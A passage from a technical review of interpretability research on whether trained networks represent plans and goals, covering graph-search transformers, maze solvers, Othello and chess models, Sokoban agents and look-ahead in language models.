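| 2 | Finds 3→8 and copies 3 | 9, 8, 3 |
| 3 | Finds 7→3 and copies 7 | 9, 8, 3, 7 |

The last position now holds the route in reverse, and the correct output is 7, the node on that route whose parent is 9. After the network outputs 7, that token occupies the last position and the climb starts again from 8. Layer 1 only prepares the edges, so a network with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ edges, or five here.

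Linear probes support this account of layer 1. Before that layer, a probe could hardly decode the goal from positions along the path (an F1 score of 0.03, where 1 is perfect), but after it the probe scored 1.00. The researchers tested the deduction heads with a stricter kind of intervention called causal scrubbing. If the layer 3 head writes only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. The researchers swapped each head's output between such pairs of trees and measured how much of the network's performance remained, where 0% is equivalent to uniform guessing. For paths of up to five edges, almost 100% remained.

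### What the network does with longer paths

Some of the 16-node trees have paths longer than five edges. For these, the network also climbs from other nodes and stores the results at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. The climb stored at each one tends to start from the same node number in every tree. Because the edge list comes before the goal in the input, the network does this without any information about the goal. If one register token holds the fragment 9→7→3 and the climb from the goal has reached 3, the network can join the two.

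Replacing the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer paths. The final two heads add a rough guess by raising the scores of the current node's children that are not leaves. In the small tree, this guess would not help choose between 4 and 7 at the root, since both have children.

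This is good evidence of a plan representation. In the example, the network must find node 3, which it will output later, to find node 7, which it outputs now. The evidence for a goal-like representation is nearly as good, but Brinkmann and colleagues swapped activations that should be equivalent and did not report trying to send the network to another leaf. In the example, that test would replace 8 with 5 in the last position after layer 1, which should make the network output 4 and then 5.

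The climb produces only one route, with no alternatives to compare, so it is not internal search in the strict sense. The register tokens come closer to such search because they hold several path fragments, most of which turn out to be irrelevant, but the network does not appear to score the fragments against one another. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upward, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.

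### Reachability in general graphs

Climbing is harder when a node can have several parents. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used directed graphs without loops, where paths can branch in both directions. Their networks had the GPT-2 architecture, except that every token could attend to every other, including later ones. They predicted only the next node on a path to the goal, so the setup is further from ordinary language modelling than Brinkmann's.

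Accuracy depended heavily on the training graphs. In random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away. A six-layer network trained on 883 million such examples did well up to four steps of look-ahead, but its accuracy fell to 26% at five. The researchers then built a "balanced" set of graphs in which all look-ahead distances were equally common and simple heuristics did not help. A network trained on these was at least 96% accurate at every distance up to 20.

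The team altered individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then altered the input to see what information those weights depended on. The results fit an algorithm in which the network stores, for each node, a set of nodes that can be reached from it. Suppose node 1's set extends to node 3, and node 3's set extends to node 5. A layer merges the two, so that node 1's set extends to node 5. If node 5's set already extends to node 9, the next layer can extend node 1's set to node 9. The reach can therefore double with every layer, whereas a deduction head adds only one step. This algorithm accounted for 92–99% of the examples tested on the balanced-trained network, and for at most 5% on an untrained one.

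This model comes closest to internal search of those in this section. It computes where many branches lead, including branches it won't take, and its answer depends on which branch contains the goal. But it compares sets of nodes rather than ranking complete routes, and a set can show that the goal is reachable without showing how to reach it. Much of the computation could also be the same whatever the goal is. Saparov and colleagues do not report a more direct test, which would be to move the goal from the correct branch's set to another branch's set and see whether the network changes its choice.

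### Limits of size and training data

The same study found that learning became much harder as graphs grew. The team trained eight-layer networks from 14 random initializations for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero for the largest graphs, which had about 50 nodes. The team then fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and increased the number of parameters from 0.9 million to 60.4 million. Larger networks improved faster at first but did not consistently need less training to reach the full solution. Networks that could write out their search as intermediate tokens needed fewer layers but still had difficulty learning on larger graphs.

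The architecture is unlikely to be the cause of these failures. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine which nodes are connected in any graph whose longest shortest path has at most $3^L$ steps, or nine steps for two layers. Yet ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs almost always failed on a graph made of two separate ten-node chains, where connected nodes are at most nine steps apart. Ye and colleagues explain that training on graphs beyond a network's capacity pushes it towards a heuristic, roughly that two nodes with many edges are probably connected. When they removed those graphs from the training data, standard transformers also learned the real algorithm.

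Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, extended the theory to networks that write out each move of a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. They proved that two layers are enough to do this, and that a network with $k\geq 3$ layers can look ahead $1+2^{k-3}$ steps. They also proved that a two-layer network can learn the procedure by gradient training on a suitably chosen curriculum and then generalise to unseen graphs. This shows that transformers can learn search by gradient training. It is consistent with the failures on larger graphs, because those networks trained on different data.

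### When correct paths teach a shortcut

Even perfect demonstrations can be poor training data for planning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) illustrates this with a path-star graph, in which several arms run outwards from a central node. Suppose the arms are A→B→C→D and A→E→F→G, and the goal is D. During training, the network is given the correct path so far, so after B it can predict C by following the only edge out of B, without using the goal. Only the choice between B and E requires looking ahead. The network learns to follow edges and guesses the first step, even though working backwards from D would make that step easy.

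The same problem arises with a behaviour clone when the recorded agents make one important choice early and then follow a corridor. The clone can predict most of their actions from the previous move, so good average accuracy may be weak evidence that it represents the goal.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a replication with two arms of five nodes and found that next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Networks also trained to predict the token after next reached 100% with half a million examples, although they still produced one token at a time when tested. In a simplified two-layer version, the extra prediction trained the first layer to attend to the end node, and the second layer then found the node leading to it, which is backward chaining on a smaller scale. On binary trees, where every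 step requires a decision, next-token training did begin to work and improved with more data and larger networks. Predicting extra tokens helped on the trees as well, so the shortcut is only part of the explanation.

Saparov and colleagues obtained good results on star graphs, but *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that they did not test decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, on them. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis did so in *The Depth Ceiling* (2026). They trained each network on arms of a single length and asked only for the first node after the centre, which removes the shortcut. An eight-layer network with the GPT-2 architecture learned to look ahead three steps but failed abruptly at four. Adding layers or attention heads did not help. In the successful networks, attention concentrated on the path between the goal and the centre, which suggests that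 they too worked backwards.

Much larger language models did only somewhat better when they had to answer without writing anything out. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to look ahead five steps. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but it managed seven after seeing examples in its prompt. Models trained on shorter arms could handle lengths of up to eight, including lengths they had failed to learn when trained on them directly. Xu and colleagues conclude that finding the strategy is harder than carrying it out. Saparov's balanced data included easy cases, so a network could first learn to look ahead a step or two and then extend the same procedure. A network trained on arms of one fixed length gets no benefit until the whole procedure works. Networks that instead learned to write out the backward steps could handle twenty steps after only 20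 training updates.

### When the graph is stored in the weights

In all of these experiments except Ye's, the input lists the graph's edges, and the graph changes with each example. *ALPINE* (2024) uses one fixed graph that never appears in the input. The network receives a start and a goal and has to learn the connections from the training paths, much as an agent trained in one building learns its layout.

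The analysis of a simplified one-layer network shows that its weights store two tables. One records which nodes are adjacent, and the other records which nodes appeared on training paths to each goal. The network combines the current node's row in the first table with the goal's row in the second to pick a neighbour of the current node that appeared on a training path to the goal.

Such a network needs the goal for every choice but has no plan, because nothing in the calculation represents a later node on the route. As a result, it can miss routes that exist. Suppose the training paths include A→B→C, C→D→E and A→X, and a user asks for a path from A to E. A→B→C→D→E is a valid route, but B never appeared on a training path to E, so the second table doesn't favor B over X. A network that chained together the connections it had learned would find the route.

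Training on correct paths also provides little pressure to detect mistakes. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, used the same kind of task but added examples in which a path takes a step where no edge exists, followed by a special "abort" token. Choosing the next node requires only the current node and the goal, but checking the last step also requires the previous node. In larger versions of the network, attention to the previous node was 2.52 times the average for earlier nodes on the path after the extra training, compared with 0.88 times without it. Learning to continue a path correctly evidently does not teach a network to tell whether the path so far is possible.

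### The maze transformers

The project *Understanding Search in Transformers* aimed to find the search process inside a transformer and then retarget it. The researchers chose mazes because the structure of mazes and their solutions is already familiar, which should make search easier to identify than in a large language model. They hypothesised that a trained network might have attention heads for neighbouring squares and an explicit representation of the target, and that it might discard dead ends or build several paths in parallel. They also expected it to represent squares it would visit later, since the right choice at a fork depends on what lies beyond it. They thought it fairly plausible, however, that the network would learn no systematic search at all.

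The input lists the open connections between squares in random order, then the start, the target and the shortest path. Each square has its own token, and the tokens themselves carry no information about position, so the network has to infer the layout from the connections. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, examined two networks. The smaller one, called "hallway", trained on mazes without forks, and the larger one, "jirpy", trained on mazes with many. On new six-by-six mazes with forks, both reached the target more reliably than they respected the walls:

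| Network | Reached the target | Path obeyed the walls | Exactly the shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | 94.5% | 37.5% | 24.2% |
| jirpy | 99.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% |

These numbers don't establish that the network pursues the target as a goal, even when its paths go through walls. Every training path ended with the target's token, which the input supplies, so the network may simply have learned how a path should end. The researchers did find an attention head that consistently attended to the marker just after the target. They suggested that a later head uses it to retrieve the target, but did not test this by intervention.

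There was clearer evidence that jirpy represented the maze itself, since linear probes could reconstruct almost all of it from the network's activations at a single token, just before the path begins. The probes worked best at layer 2, and their accuracy rose during training at about the same time as the network's performance. Hallway was trained to predict every token in the sequence, as GPT-2 was, but developed no clear linear representation of the maze, so that objective alone was not enough to produce one. Jirpy's loss covered only the path, but the networks also differed in size and training mazes, so the effect of the loss cannot be isolated.

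Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, then tested whether the map affects the path. In two new networks, which solved about 95% of their mazes, heads in the first layer combined information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that followed it. The team used sparse autoencoders to find features that represented individual connections. When they switched on the feature for a connection that did not exist, the network often took a path through the wall. Switching a feature off to close an existing connection worked less well, and in one network it always failed because the mazes in that test contained more connections than the network could handle.

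The edits show that the networks use an internal map to choose a path, but not how they use it. A network could combine the map with the target by working back from the target, by merging reachable sets or by some other method. Spies and colleagues did not look for representations of later squares or rejected branches. Neither maze paper changes the internal representation of the target while leaving the input alone, so the project's original aim of retargeting remains untested in these networks.

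*From Memories to Maps* (2025) tested whether a transformer used intermediate squares to plan its route through a gridworld. The transformer was trained to do reinforcement learning within its context, using remembered experience of the gridworld to choose moves towards a reward. If it planned by tracing a path, blocking its access to memories of the squares between its position and the goal should have impaired its choices. The tests found no evidence that it relied on those squares when choosing a move.

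## Look-ahead in networks trained on Othello, chess and Sokoban

Researchers have trained transformers on board games with different degrees of purpose behind the moves. Some games consist of random legal moves, some were played by humans trying to win, and some use moves from a chess program that searches through future positions. The researchers then looked inside the networks for representations of the board, properties of the players and future moves. A recurrent network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards alone is a useful comparison because it had no planner to imitate.

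### Othello: tracking the board without a purpose

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Each move is a single token that stands for a square, and the input doesn't include the board or the rules.

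One version of the Othello network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A network trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%), so the result was not simply due to memorising games.

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Two-layer probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network, but linear probes never got below 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. If it stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so a linear probe trained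 to detect black discs gets contradictory signals. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and it worked even for boards that legal play could never produce. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result (0.10 errors) by simply adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

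There is no reason to expect a goal in this network. As Nanda and colleagues note, the training moves were drawn uniformly from the legal ones, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. To make that prediction, the network needs to track the current board, but not who is winning or what either player will do next.

Li and colleagues trained another version on about 140,000 games between expert players. They edited each square in turn to measure its effect on the predicted move. In the random-move version, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the expert version, many other squares mattered too, which Li and colleagues attribute to strategy. The expert version also predicted illegal moves more often (5.17%), and its board was harder to decode, so some of the extra squares could reflect a less accurate model of the game.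 Since every expert was trying to win, that goal could stay implicit in the network's weights.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. But even when a model's representation of the board affects its output, the model may also use other methods to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the random-move version of Othello-GPT often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be decoded. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions, so it seems to combine the board with some simpler shortcut.

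### Chess transcripts and the strength of the players

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the expert Othello games had given poor results because there were too few of them. Many more chess games were available, so Karvonen trained GPT models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The games were written in standard notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), and the models learned to predict them one character at a time. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and usually beat the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had reached move sequences absent from the training data by the tenth turn.

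A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the model used this representation of the board, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece from the residual stream, leaving the written game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%.

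The players in these games also differed in skill. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A probe on the trained model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same probe on an untrained network. The model evidently infers something about skill from the moves. The theory of hidden variables predicts this, because strong and weak players continue the same position differently.

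Karvonen then made a skill vector, for example by subtracting the average activation in games between weaker players from the average in games between stronger ones. Adding or subtracting it changed how often the 16-layer model beat Stockfish:

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

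A possible explanation for the second row is that random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. The skill vector counteracts this inference. It works somewhat like a high return-to-go, except that the model estimates the players' skill from the game instead of reading it from the input.

Skill, though, is a property of a player rather than an outcome the player is trying to bring about. An edit that makes the model play better does not show whether the model contains a variable for winning. Such a variable would be easier to look for in a dataset where some players wanted to lose or force a draw. Karvonen also did not look for representations of future moves, so the experiments provide evidence that the model represents the board and its players, but not that it plans.

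### A chess network that learned from searches

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly plays out possible continuations from the current position. The network's policy output suggests which moves to try, and its value output estimates who will win from each position. The search visits moves more often when they lead to good positions, and the engine plays the most visited move.

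Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of the network that had learned from searches run with an earlier model. Its training target for the policy, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, is the share of visits each move received. If $N(m)$ is the number of visits to move $m$, the loss for one position is

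$$L=-\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'}N(m')}\,\ln p_\theta(m)$$

Suppose a search visits a knight sacrifice 700 times and two quiet moves 200 and 100 times. The network is then trained to give these moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its input is only the current position, but it has to predict the result of a search through many later positions, so it is learning to imitate a planner.

Leela's training resembles behaviour cloning but differs in two ways. A clone usually learns from the one action its demonstrator took, while Leela learns from how strongly the search favours each move. Leela's value output also learns from the final results of games, and it shares most of its layers with the policy. Some of what researchers find in those layers could therefore come from predicting who wins rather than from imitating the search.

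The Leela network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each of the 64 squares is a token that can attend to every other. Jenner and colleagues switched off the external search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. A slightly smaller Leela network playing without search has earned ratings above 2600 on Lichess, higher than most amateurs' ratings.

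### Finding a future move on its square

In one of Jenner and colleagues' examples, white sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn separately. If the network looks ahead, it should represent that move while still choosing the first, and the researchers guessed that it would store the information on the square where the rook will land.

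The Leela study drew on 900,000 chess puzzles but used only those that seemed to require look-ahead. In these puzzles, a much smaller network gave each of the player's correct moves a low probability, Leela found them all, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) met these conditions. In 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so the results describe one kind of tactical position much better than chess in general.

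For activation patching, the team made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the correct move for Leela but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. They then copied the activation for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. The changed square mattered most in early layers, the destination of the third move became important in the middle layers, and the destination of the first move became important in the last layers. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

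One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In the example, it would connect the rook's future square to the knight's. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads attend along the lines a particular piece moves on. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the relevant piece's heads from attending to the third move's destination, which should hide the consequences of the move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles they tested.

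They also trained a probe to find the destination of the third move. It compares the activation on each square $y$ with the activation on the first move's destination, $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $c$ is a learned constant. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network. This accuracy is possible only because the researchers selected puzzles with a single strong continuation that Leela finds.

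The probe and the patches are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They do not show that someone could rewrite the plan, because most of the patches made the correct move less likely, and the researchers did not test whether inserting a different third move would make the network choose the first move that prepares it. The experiments also covered only one line of play, so they do not show whether the network compares several.

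### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes detected the seventh move with low accuracy, though still better than in an untrained network. Patching suggested that the network uses some of this information, depending on the pattern of the moves. For example, the destination of the fifth move mattered a lot when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the fifth move went to a different square, but little when the fifth move recaptured on the square where the opponent had moved.

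The same pattern of dependence appeared at different points in a line, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism instead of learning each depth separately. But some heads mattered mainly when checkmate was near, and others when it was not. A large collection of tactical patterns might also produce this degree of specialisation. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

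Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network favoured two good lines about equally. Patching the destination square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore seems to develop more than one candidate line, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. However, it may compare the lines only in the final step, where the probabilities of all the moves have to add up to one, so damaging one line automatically makes the others more likely.

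### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Leela sometimes ranks the correct move first at an intermediate layer but plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call the puzzles where this happens "forgotten puzzles". They identified them by adapting the logit lens to convert the activations at an intermediate layer into the move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

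Look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed that the third move's destination was important, and a probe identified it up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move in 97% of cases. But the policy usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. To test this, they steered the network to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles in that collection that no layer had previously solved, so it must do more than recover solutions that earlier layers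 had found. Chess puzzles contain many sacrifices, and a general push towards aggressive play would help with them.

The researchers then ran the search that normally supplies the training targets. On the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so a network that imitated the search perfectly would have played that move. The network had learned a form of look-ahead that often agrees with the search, but also a preference for safety that sometimes overrides the look-ahead's result.

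Leela's errors in these puzzles consistently favour safe moves, but a habit that usually predicts the search well could explain them without any separate goal. This complicates the suggestion that a consistent bias in a predictor's errors could reveal an objective of its own. A researcher who finds a plan inside an imitator must also check that the plan determines its actions.

### An agent that learned Sokoban from rewards

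In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. It can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner may make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned to solve four-box levels by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or a built-in simulator of the game.

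The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with a grid of memory cells that match the squares of the board. Its three layers run three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move, so the agent can keep working on a plan while it acts.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would represent two things for each square:

- Agent Approach Direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
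- Box Push Direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

For instance, if the agent is going to push a box right along three squares and then down, the box direction should be right on those three squares and down at the corner. Linear probes given only the 32 numbers in one square's memory predicted both variables much better than probes given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with one missing.

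These routes developed over several steps. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often at the same time. In one example, the agent first represented a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to. To test whether extra computation improved the plan, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. The probes predicted its later moves more accurately with each run. During training, the agent began to solve more levels after such a pause at about the same time as the two representations appeared.

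### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the plan controls the agent, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer route. They counted the edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

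| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' results for the agent's route varied widely between sets of random vectors, so 27.8% is only a rough baseline. The trained vectors were much more reliable. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the probes also showed a new route beyond the squares where the edit specified a direction.

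The Sokoban result is stronger evidence of a plan than the chess experiments, because the researchers chose an alternative plan and the agent carried it out. It does not identify a separate representation of the goal, since the boxes still had to reach the targets shown on the board and the edits changed only how they got there. A test of the goal would edit the network's representation of a target's location while leaving the board unchanged, then check whether the agent pushed a box to the new location from different starting positions.

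### How the network builds and revises a route

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, analysed another DRC agent and found that probes could predict over 90% of its box moves 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plans tended to be worse than usual when a circle began and to improve faster than usual while it lasted. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time for computation.

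*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the same network constructs its routes. The memory has 96 channels, each a map of the board. In some of these channels, activity on a square means a box there will move in a certain direction. If a box has to go right and then down to a target, activity in a "right" channel starts at the box and spreads to the squares on its right. Activity in a "down" channel starts near the target and spreads upwards, against the direction of travel. The convolutional weights perform both extensions, and other weights join the segments at the corner.

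When a route runs into a wall, negative activity appears there and travels back along the route, erasing it until another route can replace it. If two routes from the same box remain, their channels suppress each other until only the more active one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the competing channels left both active. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the agent depends on these maps by erasing, at each step, the stored contents of the 59 channels that represent paths. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

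Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser with an internal plan and a learned value function. It generates competing routes and selects one, which fits a broad definition of internal search. But the strength of a route's activity doesn't reflect the penalty for its steps, and the agent usually takes the shorter route because that one connects to the target first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. In the 2024 study, the team looked for a representation of each plan's value, found none, and tentatively concluded that the agent does not search by comparing such values. The later analysis makes a good case for search by competition between routes, but a weaker one for a separate objective that scores them.

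### What an imitator can copy

Leela and the Sokoban agent both represent future moves, although Leela learned by imitating a planner's decisions and the Sokoban agent learned only from rewards. Finding a plan in a network therefore doesn't show which kind of training produced it. As with the tree-climbing transformer, a network can learn some look-ahead just by predicting the choices of a process that looks ahead.

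| | Leela's policy network | Sokoban agents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training | Results of another model's searches, plus game results | Rewards for the agent's own play |
| Computation before a move | 15 layers, once | Three layers, three times, with memory from earlier moves |
| Furthest future move decoded | The seventh, weakly | About 50 steps ahead |
| Effect of editing the plan | Shifts preference away from a line of play | Makes the agent follow a chosen route |

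The last two rows are not a fair measure of planning ability. A Sokoban agent's route is laid out across the board and only the agent moves the boxes, while in chess the best third move may depend on the opponent's reply.

The networks also differ in how long they can work on a plan. Leela's search can keep examining positions for as long as the engine allows, but the policy network must produce an answer after 15 layers. It can't carry out the full search, so it has to learn a shorter computation that gives similar results. The recurrent Sokoban agent can repeat its layers by waiting, and its plan improves as it does. A network may not need such a loop to represent a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report a causally important plan in a ResNet, a feed-forward network, trained on the same game, and Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in one. But most of the other main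 findings about the recurrent agent did not carry over to the ResNet. The loop may therefore contribute more to revising and extending plans than to representing them.

None of these experiments trained a transformer to imitate the Sokoban agent. Doing so would separate the effects of training and architecture more cleanly. The transformer would probably learn to walk in circles, because the agent does so in the recordings it would be trained to predict. Circling might help it little, because the extra moves give a transformer more positions to read from but don't lengthen its chain of computation unless the moves themselves record intermediate results.

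Nanda had guessed that an imitator would lack the vestigial parts of the agent it copied. Here the imitator could acquire a vestigial behaviour, a pause that helped the original agent think but does nothing for the copy. A researcher could test this by making the imitator skip the circles. If it still solved as many levels, the circles would be mere imitation. If it failed most often on the levels where the original agent had paced longest, the missing loop would be a likely cause.

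## Training GPT-2 without an incentive to prepare for later tokens

A good chess or Sokoban move depends on the moves that follow it, so looking ahead has an obvious benefit for a network trained on such games. The benefit is less obvious for a language model, which is scored on one token at a time. Still, researchers can decode some later tokens from a language model's activations before the model produces them.

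### Reading the token after next

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers asked whether the residual stream at "in" already encodes "York" as well as "New".

They fitted linear probes and transplanted the vector from "in" into an unrelated prompt to see whether GPT-J would still produce the original continuation. The transplant worked best when the new prompt consisted of ten vectors trained for the purpose, recovering the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of common word pairs. The token after next was easiest to recover from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to recover from the last layer.

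These figures come from favourable cases. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and the transplant method also supplied the tokens in between, so some of the success with "York" comes from seeing "New". Accuracy ranged from 26% where GPT-J was unsure of its next token to 95% where it was nearly certain. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) fitted linear probes to three larger models on ordinary text. The probes were less accurate for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing frequent tokens.

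Even successful decoding of later tokens does not show that the model prepares for them. To predict "New", GPT-J has to retrieve the fact that the arena is in New York, and that fact also determines "York".

### Two explanations

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named the two possibilities in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In **pre-caching**, the network computes something at one position that is useless for the current prediction but helps later ones. With **breadcrumbs**, the network computes only what helps the current prediction, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

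Next-token training can reward pre-caching because attention connects the positions. The prediction at position $j$ depends on the computation there and also on what attention retrieves from earlier positions, so an error at $j$ sends a training signal back to them. Suppose $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights in use at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the expected loss at position $j$. All the copies are the same, so the total gradient is

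$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $j>i$ change the computation at one position to improve the prediction at a later one. Only the $j>i$ terms can reward pre-caching. A sequence of 64 predictions has 64 terms with $j=i$ and 2,016 with $j>i$. But when Wu and colleagues measured both parts during the training of Pythia-410M, an open language model, the $j=i$ part was consistently larger.

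The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, by janus, had described this incentive a year earlier. It gives the example of a model that retrieves the location of the Eiffel Tower as soon as it reads the name, although the next word is almost certainly "is". A network with limited capacity may even predict an easy token less accurately to prepare for a harder one. But training still doesn't reward it for steering the text towards something easier to predict, because the training text is fixed.

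### Myopic training and the myopia gap

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues removed the terms with $j>i$ from the gradient. In this **myopic training**, each position can still read earlier ones, but its errors no longer change what they compute. Ideally, the resulting weights $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\ldots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

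where the last argument is the weights at the current position and the others are the weights at earlier positions. In other words, no other weights would make better current predictions from the same past. The **myopia gap** is the extra loss of the best such network compared with the best network of any kind:

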